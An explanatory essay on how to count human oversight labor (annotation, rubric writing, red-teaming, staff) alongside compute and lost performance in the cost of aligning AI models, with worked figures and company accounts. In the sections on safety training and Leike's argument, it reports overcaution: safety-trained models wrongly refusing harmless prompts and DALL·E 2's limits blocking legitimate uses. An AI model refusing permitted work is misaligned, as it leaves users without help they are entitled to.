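# How to count human oversight labor in the cost of aligning AI systems

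## What alignment costs and the human work behind it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend, within limits meant to prevent harm. It takes time and money because developers run extra training on expensive chips and pay people to write example answers, rate a model's replies, provoke it into misbehaving and judge whether it is fit for release. Such work is called human oversight labor, which includes anything people do to guide, test or judge a model's behavior. The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned system over an equally capable unaligned one.

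The alignment tax can take forms other than money. The reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, counts developer time, lost performance and extra compute (the computation used to train or run a model). The entry also describes two extremes. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to release an unaligned system. If it were total, alignment would destroy all of a model's usefulness, and developers would have to choose between an unaligned system and none. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and where they fall depends a good deal on what one includes in the tax.

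### From lost time to three taxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, described the cost of alignment in terms of time. His 2017 essay, now on the Alignment Forum, compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less. He drew much of his support from other kinds of engineering, such as NASA software that cost 100 times as much per line because of repeated reviews. His argument is therefore about what is normal in safety-critical work, and no AI project had yet measured the delay. He also lists human oversight as a source of delay, since a system whose every major event needs human review can run only as fast as its reviewers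 work.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "alignment tax". Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the first recorded use to his August 2019 talk at EA Global in San Francisco, and notes that he credited Yudkowsky with the idea. In the talk, Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), which links to the talk, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the tax covers only the cost of getting a system to try to do what people want, not the cost of making it competent. This distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply when counting labor costs, because the same rater often corrects both kinds of problem.

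Researchers who trained language models soon narrowed the term "alignment tax" to mean lost performance. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless lowers its test scores. On coding problems, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, so the tax could be negative. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) also defines the tax by performance alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which analyzes the race to build artificial general intelligence, describes it as a "computational and temporal burden". Neither definition clearly includes wages.

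Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, included human labor in the cost of alignment. His *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divides that cost into three parts. The performance tax is the capability a model loses through alignment. The development tax is the effort and money spent aligning it, including researchers' time, compute and pay for human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had already sorted AI systems by performance, cost and date, and explained why date can matter most. In a race where the first system past some threshold takes control, a project with twice the capability at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. Later work adopted Leike's version, including *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful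 requests in programming.

Leike classed human feedback as a development cost, but human work also affects how long alignment takes. He listed seven steps between a pretrained model and a finished assistant, and four of them involve collecting prompts, example answers or comparisons, or having people evaluate the result. The sequence took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. OpenAI could later produce a good model in about three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. Leike did not expect this saving to last, because the old sequence will no longer suffice once models do work that people struggle to evaluate.

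### Who does the work

A language model first learns from a vast body of writing to predict what text is likely to come next, but this skill does not by itself make it follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses this by training the model toward answers that people rated highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and are unusually open about the people involved.

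OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful text. The contractors had to write some of the prompts themselves because customers rarely sent the original GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions. They then wrote example answers, and engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. Writing such answers, or rating a model's, is called annotation.

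Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine of the model's answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons, and the size of the dataset is a poor guide to the hours behind it. The task required careful reading and judgment more than credentials. Researchers also trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room, and none of that work would show up on a contractor's bill. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a complex task.

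The rankings then trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and an answer and returns a score r. For every pair in which a contractor preferred answer a to answer b, training reduces the quantity

−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores amount to a prediction that people would choose a half the time; a lead of two points amounts to about 88%. In the last stage GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning pushed GPT-3 toward higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the version that had learned by imitation. No contractor labeled anything at this stage. In the accounts it would look like pure compute, although every score in it descends from somebody's ranking.

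Human ratings are now one of three common sources of reward, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria by which a person or a model grades an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubrics directly as training rewards and got better results than with a single overall rating. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum over all the criteria, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. For a question about a medicine, the rubric might give 0.5 for the correct dose, 0.3 for a warning about overdose and 0.2 for advice on when to see a doctor. An answer with the correct dose and the advice but no warning would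 earn 0.7.

Someone has to decide that the warning is worth 0.3, and trained people make such decisions differently, so an hour of one expert's work is not interchangeable with an hour of another's. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators trained in grading business-school cases each wrote rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, but those of any two annotators differed by 3.6 criteria on average, and in one case the annotators' scores for the same response ranged from 0% to 100%. These rubrics were written for a benchmark rather than for training a model, but the writing task is much the same.

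The gap between what rubrics cost to write and what they cost to apply can be enormous. In a demonstration for *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a small model with 402 prompts, each with about 7.4 criteria that experts had curated, or roughly 3,000 criteria in all. A commercial model did the grading for about $12. If experts at $150 an hour had spent just five minutes on each criterion, their work would have cost about $37,000. The demonstration did not have to pay for it, because the criteria came with an existing dataset. (Models can also draft rubrics, though *JudgmentBench* (2026) treats it as an open question whether these match experts' rubrics in professions where the right answer is itself in dispute.)

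Annotation has also become more technical. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) needed people to decide whether the output of a coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks on its own, met a given criterion. The study tried out five professional teams and kept the most accurate. Its members gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which looks like the simplest kind of annotation, but they were expected to know Python, Linux and technical English well enough to follow long records of what the agent did. They had at least an undergraduate education and earned more than the local market rate.

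Large developers combine these methods, guided by a written statement of how the model should behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes training the model toward the values in a document called a constitution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using many worked examples to teach the model its equivalent, the Model Spec. Anthropic also hires workers through data-work platforms to rate answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing. Its passage on these workers stresses fair pay but gives no headcount, hours or pay rates.

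Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. It takes ingenuity, and testing for dangers in biology or computer security also takes specialist knowledge. OpenAI used people inside and outside the company to test GPT-6 Astra, alongside automated attackers. The attacks found in this work remain useful for later tests, and OpenAI checked Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing.

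Before releasing a model, Anthropic reviews it using automated tests, red-teaming by outside experts, third-party assessments and uplift trials, which are experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It may skip the uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, so the amount of expert work depends on that judgment as well as on the model's size. The reviewers produce a risk assessment and, eventually, a decision. At OpenAI, Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it, and a monitoring system now pages people who can halt the model's work inside the company. Some oversight labor therefore continues for as long as the model runs.

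### Putting hours and compute into one sum

Developers say so little about hours and pay that this comparison uses an invented project, and all its figures are made up. Suppose a developer has spent $1,000 million on a model before alignment begins. Alignment then requires the following.

| Input | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for alignment | | | $20m |
| Annotation | 500,000 hours | $12 an hour | $6m |
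| Expert work, such as rubric writing and review | 60,000 hours | $150 an hour | $9m |
| Red-teaming | 20,000 hours | $250 an hour | $5m |
| Alignment staff | 40 staff-years | $500,000 a year | $20m |
| All human work | | | $40m |

Adding up the hours doesn't give a useful measure of cost. At 2,000 hours per staff-year, people worked 660,000 hours. Annotators account for 76% of that time but 15% of the money, while permanent staff account for 12% of the time and half the money. Compute is measured in operations, not hours. Dollars provide a common unit, but a dollar total depends on three decisions, each of which can change it substantially.

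One difficulty is deciding which labor costs to include. The InstructGPT contractors ranked answers for helpfulness as well as for truth and harm, and people came to prefer a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Because the rankings made the model more useful as well as better behaved, it is not obvious that their full cost should be counted as an alignment cost.

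A wage shows what the developer paid, which may differ from what the work is worth or from what the next hour would cost if qualified people are scarce. An hour of red-teaming at $250 costs as much as almost 21 hours of annotation, but those 21 hours will not necessarily uncover the flaw that a skilled attacker finds in one hour.

The accounting period matters because much of the work done for one model can be reused for later ones. Rubrics, rankings and known attacks all carry over, which is part of how OpenAI went from nine months to three. Charging all of this work to the first model overstates its cost and understates the cost of its successors.

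There are four views of what the cost of alignment includes. The narrowest includes only compute and lost performance, which leaves out the $40 million of human work. A broader view includes everything the developer spends, at the prices it pays. An investment view treats part of the oversight work as creating a lasting asset, so each model should bear only its share of the yearly cost of using that asset. The widest view adds work that the developer gets free or for less than it is worth, from users or poorly paid annotators. Supporters of these views disagree about which work counts as alignment and which only makes a model more capable, and about whether AI reviewers can replace scarce human ones. They also disagree about whether any of this matters in practice, since a wrong figure does harm only if some laboratory would have acted differently with the right one.

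## Counting compute and lost performance only

The narrowest view of the cost leaves out wages, even though people do much of the work. There is a serious argument for leaving them out, but many published measurements do so without giving it.

### The case for leaving wages out

Compute is easy to measure. A developer knows how many chips ran and for how long, and a rental price turns chip-hours into dollars. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a typical way to report what a large model cost. Its own model, an open one with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, a figure any reader can check. Annotation hours do not allow a similar calculation, because laboratories rarely publish them and they are not interchangeable.

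Human work also grows more slowly than compute as models get bigger. Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, wrote that most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the size of the model, and that aligning one ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort. A set of rankings costs the same whichever model learns from it, whereas every training step on a larger model needs more operations. Let C be the cost of a model before alignment and H the cost of the human work, and suppose that alignment compute is a constant share c of C. The whole cost of alignment, as a share of C, is then

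(cC + H) / C = c + H/C.

In the invented sample project, with $20 million of compute and $40 million of human work, c is 2% and H/C is 4%. If the next model costs ten times as much and H stays the same, H/C falls to 0.4% while c stays at 2%. With enough growth, the human term becomes negligible.

Customers never see the wage bill, but they notice when a model gets worse at something they need. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch to a competitor. He gave the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety limits that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer limits and won more users, although he conceded that the products also differed in other ways.

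A developer can also pay for a set of rankings once, while lost performance recurs with every query. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion running its models in 2025, though the estimate relies on press reports and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. If alignment made every answer 2% more expensive to produce, a company with that bill would pay an extra $54 million a year, more than all the human work in the sample project. This is probably the best argument for the narrow view, because it holds even if the human work is expensive.

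### The compute behind InstructGPT

The best-known figures are those Ouyang and colleagues gave for InstructGPT in 2022, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Teaching it to imitate the contractors' answers took another 4.9, and the final version with reinforcement learning took 60, for a total of 64.9, or 1.8% of the original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment cost little compared with pretraining and that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment would help more than training a larger model.

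They were less precise about the cost of human labor. They wrote that data collection and training compute, including experiments, cost "a fraction" of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, but did not say what fraction. The 1.8% is therefore a firm figure for the part of the cost they measured, but the rest can't be estimated from it.

The figure also leaves out some compute. It covers two training runs of the largest model, but OpenAI also trained two smaller models and a reward model, and ran an unstated number of experiments. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the reward model needed only about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly 0.03 petaflop/s-days. But the reward model was trained on the contractors' rankings, so a table of operations would show almost nothing for a step that took a great deal of human work.

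Experiments are probably the larger omission. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small part of all research and development compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclose the spending. If alignment work is similar, counting only final runs misses most of the compute as well as all of the labor.

Compute is also not quite as comparable in practice as in principle. The same 2023 paper estimated that the second half of the InstructGPT process, the part built on comparisons, took about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, reinforcement learning alone took 1.6%. Only the developer can measure the compute directly, and an outsider who estimates it from parameter counts and dataset sizes can be off by a factor of eight.

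The 1.8% share from InstructGPT is also out of date. Ettinger and colleagues spent about nine of their 56 days, or 16%, on post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. They ran each stage several times to find good settings. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits part of that model's strength to a larger post-training budget. Much of this post-training compute goes to teaching mathematics, coding and the use of tools, so the 16% does not measure alignment alone.

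### Turning lost performance into compute

Lost capability normally shows up as a lower test score, which is awkward to add to a total cost. Leike proposed converting it into compute. Suppose a model scores Z on some task before alignment and a lower Z′ afterwards. The developer can often recover the difference by using more compute when the model runs, for instance by having it write several answers and keeping the best. If getting from Z′ back to Z takes T% more compute, the alignment tax on that task is T%.

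Leike gave two examples. If the aligned model always has to write two answers where the unaligned one writes one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks, he put the tax at 4 × 10% = 40%. The second calculation is slightly inconsistent with the first because it counts all four answers instead of only the three additional ones, which would make the tax 3 × 10% = 30%. This doesn't affect the idea, but anyone who uses the method should count only additional answers.

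A little probability shows how a score turns into a tax. If a model gets a question right with probability p on each independent try, and something reliably picks out a right answer when there is one, then n tries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If alignment lowers a model's score from 75% to 50%, the tax depends on how much repeated tries help. If each try has an independent 50% chance of success on every question, at least one of two tries will succeed 75% of the time. Doubling the compute then restores the original score, so the tax is 100%. But if the model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, no number of tries will help, and the tax is infinite. Two models with the same score can therefore have very different taxes, and a developer has to run the extra samples to find out how large the tax is.

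The method also requires a way to choose the best answer. In mathematics a program can often do this at almost no cost. For an essay or a medical question, the developer needs a person or a reward model, and a reward model like InstructGPT's is trained on rankings that people were paid to make. For these tasks, the tax can't be measured without some of the labor that this view excludes.

### What safety training does to test scores

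Researchers seldom carry out Leike's conversion. They usually report only the drop in score, as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does. The reported drops range from none to severe.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss near the disastrous end of the range. The researchers worked with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It averaged 63.4% on three tests of competition mathematics and graduate-level science (AIME24, MATH500 and GPQA), and gave harmful answers to 60% of a set of harmful questions. The researchers then trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals, in two versions. In one version, every example contained the same short thought, that the model should not answer the question, followed by a refusal. This reduced harmful answers to 0.8%, but it also reduced the reasoning average to 32.5%, below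 that of the ordinary model from which s1.1 was made. In the other version, the examples contained long reasoning before the refusal. The reasoning average fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the harmful questions.

Huang and colleagues report 0.167 hours of machine time for the short refusals and 0.245 hours for the long ones, on eight H200 chips. That is at most two chip-hours, worth a few dollars. They report no human hours. Their harmful questions and the model that judged the answers came from BeaverTails, an existing dataset of human preferences, so other people had already done that part of the work at someone else's expense.

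The size of this loss depends heavily on how researchers prepare the training data. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the loss came from training a model on text unlike its own. They first reproduced it in s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the same model. Training on the short refusals cut its average score on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. They then had the model rewrite the same examples in its own words before training on them, and used an automatic filter to remove botched rewrites. The average fell only to 48.7%, and the share of safe responses was nearly as high, at 96.3% compared with 99.5% after training on the original examples. People checked some of the safety verdicts by hand because the automatic judge was known to raise false alarms, but Xie and colleagues don't report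 how many hours this took.

The newest of these measurements finds almost no loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models on safety and on ordinary reasoning problems at the same time, and changed the safety updates wherever the two conflicted. Each kind of training pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Call these directions g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, a step toward safety is also a step away from good reasoning, and the method replaces g_s with

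g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

This removes the part of the safety step that would undo gains in reasoning. If reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and the safety step is (−0.5, 1), the corrected step is (0, 1), which goes just as far toward safety without undoing any reasoning. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, but it held up well in the experiments. Across five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, a model with 7 billion parameters went from 65.5% to 64.8%, and one with 14 billion went from 73.4% to 73.8%. For the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, Sun and colleagues report only one knowledge test, MMLU, on which the score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. GPT-4o graded the safety of the answers during training. They say that people validated its grading, but they don't report the hours this took in the main text.

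Even here, the size of the loss depends on the test. Sun and colleagues also tried harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The original model wrongly refused about 5% of them, and the safety-trained one about 48%. Further training on harmless prompts lowered this to 22%. Judging by its safety scores, the version that refused 48% is the same 7-billion-parameter model that lost less than a point on reasoning. Customers would see a lower rate of wrongful refusals because most everyday requests are nothing like these prompts, but they would still see some, and tests of mathematics and coding cannot detect them.

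The alignment tax can consist entirely of refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measures it as additional refusals on culturally sensitive questions and finds that the answers models still gave were no less accurate after alignment. Among 17 models of known size, the tax did not reliably rise or fall with size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such work, notes that studies of the alignment tax measure different things and advises against assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

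Developers can also intervene before a model becomes an assistant. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the group Geodesic Research added artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems to the initial training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The average score on seven tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training with different random starting points, so part of the difference may be chance. Unusually, they want the safety tax to include how hard a technique is to implement as well as the capability lost, which comes close to including labor. In the acknowledgments, they thank one team for curating hundreds of thousands of stories and another for a labeled collection of writing on AI safety. This work is human oversight labor, but the paper gives no hours or cost for it.

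### The sample project and its fixed costs

Under the narrow rule, the sample project has an alignment tax of $20 million on $1,000 million, or 2%, provided the model lost no capability. If it did lose some, the developer needs a second figure, the performance tax. If the aligned model takes 3% more compute to run and running it costs $500 million a year, the performance tax is $15 million a year. Adding the percentages to get a 5% tax would be a mistake, because the first is a share of what the model cost to build and the second is a share of what it costs to run. Neither figure includes the $40 million of human work, which is twice the compute cost that the rule counts.

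Leaving out human labor is fair when the decision cannot change how much of it is needed. A developer that already has its human rankings and is choosing between two ways of training on them can compare compute and test scores and ignore the wages it has already paid. The same goes for deciding how many answers to sample per question. But the omission can mislead when the options need different amounts of human work. If one method needs $12 million of compute and no new labor, and another needs $4 million of compute and $15 million of rubric writing, counting only compute and lost performance would favor the second, even though it costs $7 million more in total.

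The argument from growth has a similar limit, because it works in both directions. If the human bill is $40 million whatever the size of the model, the shares look like this:

| Cost of the model before alignment | Alignment compute | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | 2% | 40% |
| $1,000m | 2% | 4% |
| $10,000m | 2% | 0.4% |

Human labor may be a negligible part of the cost for the largest developers, but it is nearly the whole cost for a small one. Zhu and Kang give an extreme example in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, took $360 of compute to train, and they estimate that its 600 annotated examples would cost about $60,000 to produce. Those examples taught a skill and had little to do with alignment, but annotation for alignment does not become cheaper because a model is small.

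The cost of human labor is also unlikely to stay at $40 million as models grow. Leike partly retracted his claim in the next sentence, where he observed that a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team. He roughly guessed that the total cost of developing InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's, which is about three to eleven times the 1.8% for compute. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 training prompts for their smallest model and 15,000 for their largest. The increase cost little because the prompts came from existing collections, but a developer commissioning its own would have paid for each one.

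Industry-wide figures do not support leaving out human labor as too small to count. Zhu and Kang found that the combined estimated 2024 revenue of data-labeling companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI was about 3.1 times the cost of compute for the final training runs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. This comparison overstates labor's relative cost because it includes the companies' revenue from all kinds of work but only the final training runs of a handful of models, not experiments. Compute is the largest expense in Epoch AI's company accounts, which measure it much more broadly. Even so, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, against $142 million on research and development compute, and Z.ai spent $72 million against $183 million in the first half of the year. Only some of that staff time and compute goes to alignment.

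## Counting everything the developer spends

On the full-expense view, the cost of alignment is everything the developer pays for it, including payments to chip suppliers, data vendors and its own staff. This is roughly what Leike meant by the development tax. One argument for this view is that a manager who has to approve an alignment plan needs to know how much money it will take, and a dollar spent on rubric writers can't be spent on chips. Another is that developers hold the invoices and payroll records, so an auditor could check the total. Outsiders have to estimate it and can easily confuse prices that look alike.

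### Adding up the bill

Suppose a developer buys several kinds of outside work. For each kind, let h be the number of hours and b the hourly rate that the vendor bills. The full expense is

h₁b₁ + h₂b₂ + … + S + M + Q + R + T + K,

where S is the pay of the developer's own alignment staff, M is what it spends on managing the outside workers, Q is quality checks, R is rework, T is tools and K is compute.

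The rate b has to be what the vendor charges, which is well above what the worker earns. Mercor, a company that recruits lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to train and test AI models, pays them 60–70% of what it bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Experts in the sample project cost $150 an hour. If they receive two-thirds of that, they earn $100, and the vendor keeps $50 to cover recruiting, screening, software and its profit. Over 60,000 hours, the developer pays $9 million and the vendor keeps $3 million of it.

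It is easy to count that $3 million twice. Someone who multiplies the hours by the billed rate and then adds the vendor's overhead gets $12 million, but the developer paid only $9 million. Starting from wages also works ($6 million for the experts plus $3 million for the vendor), as long as the estimate uses only one method. M and Q should likewise cover only the developer's own managers and checkers, because b already includes the cost of the vendor's. Adding data vendors' revenue to the expenses of the AI companies that buy from them would count the same money twice across a whole industry.

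The cost of rework depends on the contract. If the developer pays for all the work and rejects a fraction f of it, h usable hours require h/(1 − f) paid hours. With a rejection rate of 20%, the sample project's 500,000 annotation hours become 625,000, and the bill rises from $6 million to $7.5 million. If the vendor has to redo bad work for free, R is zero, although the vendor has probably built the expense into its rate. Having a second annotator repeat a tenth of the work as a check adds 50,000 hours, or $0.6 million.

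Staff costs should include pay in shares. Z.ai recorded about 500 million yuan of payroll costs in the first half of 2025, nearly a third of it for shares, which an estimate based on salaries alone would have missed. Staff costs also depend on which researchers are included. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike allowed that the whole alignment research community's effort might count as a development cost of future, far more capable AI. He did not think it belonged in the budget for today's models, which don't need a permanent solution to the alignment problem. If ten of the sample project's 40 staff worked only on such long-term research, excluding them would reduce S by $5 million.

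If the sample project's figures already include management, checks, rework and tools, alignment cost $60 million in total, with $40 million for human work and $20 million for compute. That is 6% of the $1 billion that the model cost before alignment, compared with 2% for compute alone.

To compare that 6% with anyone else's percentage, we need to know what the $1,000 million covers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Suppose the sample project's $1,000 million pays for all the research behind the model, and only $100–230 million of it went to the final run. The same $60 million is then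 6% of the total research cost and 26–60% of the cost of the final run, and a developer could truthfully report either percentage.

### What InstructGPT cost beyond its compute

OpenAI's InstructGPT has figures for both ways of counting. Its compute came to 1.8% of GPT-3's training, while Leike's rough guess for the total cost is 5–20%. That guess also covers building the software for reinforcement learning from human feedback, hiring and managing the raters, and the researchers' effort, so the cost of the raters alone does not explain the gap between the two figures.

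The two percentages also measure different things. One is a share of operations and the other a share of money, and an operation does not always cost the same. Denain and Wu use this formula to turn operations into dollars:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a program achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for ordinary training but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time writing answers. At round figures of 25% and 10%, and $2 an hour for a modern H800 chip (989 trillion operations per second at its peak), GPT-3's training run would cost about $707,000 and InstructGPT's final runs about $30,000, or 4.3% as much. That is more than twice the share of operations, and nearly all of the difference comes from the lower utilization in reinforcement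 learning. OpenAI would have paid more for both because chips were slower then.

A second correction has the opposite effect. Leike compared InstructGPT with everything OpenAI spent on developing GPT-3, which must have exceeded the cost of one training run. If that run was a quarter of the total, InstructGPT's final runs cost about 1% of it. The remaining 4–19% in Leike's guess would have gone on experiments, engineers and contractors.

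OpenAI did not give a cost for the contractors' work, so estimating their share of that spending requires assumptions. The following are guesses: 20 minutes to write an answer, 15 minutes to rank a set of four to nine answers, and an extra 25% for training, questions and duplicate work.

| Work | Prompts | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing example answers | 13,000 | 20 | 4,333 |
| Ranking the model's answers | 33,000 | 15 | 8,250 |
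| Training, questions and duplicates | | | 3,146 |
| Total | | | 15,729 |

At a billed rate of $30 an hour, this comes to about $470,000. Halving the times and paying $20 would lower it to $157,000, while doubling the times and paying $60 would raise it to $1.9 million. These figures exclude the people who evaluated the finished models. Even so, the middle estimate is about 16 times what the final runs would cost on modern chips, so a compute figure alone misses most of the project's cost.

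Researchers probably cost much more than the contractors, though. If ten people worked on InstructGPT for the full nine months at the sample project's rate of $500,000 a year, they would cost $3.75 million, or eight times the contractors' bill. The team size is another guess, but the two costs would be about equal only if the team had just one or two people. Adding only annotation to a compute figure therefore probably leaves out most of the cost of human work.

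### Oversight labor in company accounts

Publicly traded companies have to publish their expenses, which should make guesses like these unnecessary. Epoch AI's full breakdown uses published accounts for Z.ai and MiniMax, and press reports for Anthropic.

| | Z.ai, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $183m | $142m | $4,100m |
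| Compute for running models | $9m | $38m | $2,700m |
| Staff | $72m | $48m | $2,900m, including other costs |
| Other | $48m | $86m | |
| Total | $312m | $314m | $9,700m |

Annotation bought from a vendor is neither compute nor staff pay, so it should fall under "other", and the total for that category is the most a developer can have spent on it. This upper limit is $48 million for Z.ai, or 15% of its expenses, and $86 million for MiniMax, or 27%. Anthropic's accounts give no useful limit because the same $2.9 billion figure includes both annotation and salaries.

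These ceilings are much too high, since "other" also includes rent, lawyers and advertising. For MiniMax, Epoch AI also appears to have counted investment gains and other income as expenses. The company's own expense lines add up to about $283 million rather than $314 million, and the $31 million difference matches that income for the period. Removing it lowers "other" to about $55 million, of which MiniMax spent $36 million promoting its products.

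Z.ai published a more detailed breakdown of its research expenses when it listed its shares in Hong Kong:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing services | 17.3% | 58.9% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| Payroll | 49.8% | 26.0% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Depreciation and amortization | 17.4% | 9.3% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Outsourced services | 13.5% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Other | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
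| Total, in yuan | 84m | 529m | 2,195m | 1,595m |

Outsourced services are mainly research tasks that Z.ai pays other firms to do, such as cleaning data and evaluating models. In the first half of 2025 they cost 52 million yuan, or a little over $7 million. This category probably includes purchased annotation for research, so its total is a much tighter upper limit on that spending than $48 million.

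Z.ai mentions data annotation explicitly only under its cost of revenue, which is what it spends on serving customers. Outsourced services made up 6.7% of that cost in 2024 and 6.5% in the first half of 2025, and readers could easily mistake these figures for annotation's share of research spending. The 6.5% was about 6 million yuan, or less than $1 million. Adding the two lines together shows that Z.ai spent at most roughly $8 million on purchased annotation in those six months, which is less than 3% of its expenses.

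The table also bears on the argument that human work becomes negligible as models grow. Payroll and outsourced services together fell from 63% of Z.ai's research expenses in 2022 to 17% in 2024, which is consistent with that argument. But spending on them still grew about sevenfold in those two years, while spending on computing services grew about a hundredfold. In the first half of 2025 their share rose to 20%, and Z.ai spent more on outsourced services in those six months than in all of 2024. These figures cover research of every kind, so they don't directly measure the cost of alignment.

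MiniMax seems to have spent even less on outside help. Of its $180 million in research expenses for the first nine months of 2025, it spent $142 million on cloud computing for training and about $35 million on research staff, including pay in shares. It reported outsourced technical services together with travel and professional expenses, for a total of $2.7 million.

Oversight labor is not necessarily cheap everywhere. Both companies may employ annotators directly, in which case the cost is part of payroll. A developer can also benefit from oversight work that another company paid for. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. People at Anthropic and its vendors had already worked on Claude. If the copying replaced annotation that MiniMax would otherwise have bought, MiniMax's accounts understate the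 cost of aligning a model from scratch.

Neither company has a line item for oversight, because its costs are spread across other categories. A researcher who designs a safety test is counted under payroll, a doctor who grades the answers through a vendor under outsourced services, and a model that does the grading under computing. Z.ai divides its staff into research, sales and administration, with 657 of its 883 employees in research in mid-2025. A member of the research staff might spend the morning on refusals and the afternoon on coding skills. Separating the two would require timesheets and a rule for work that serves both purposes.

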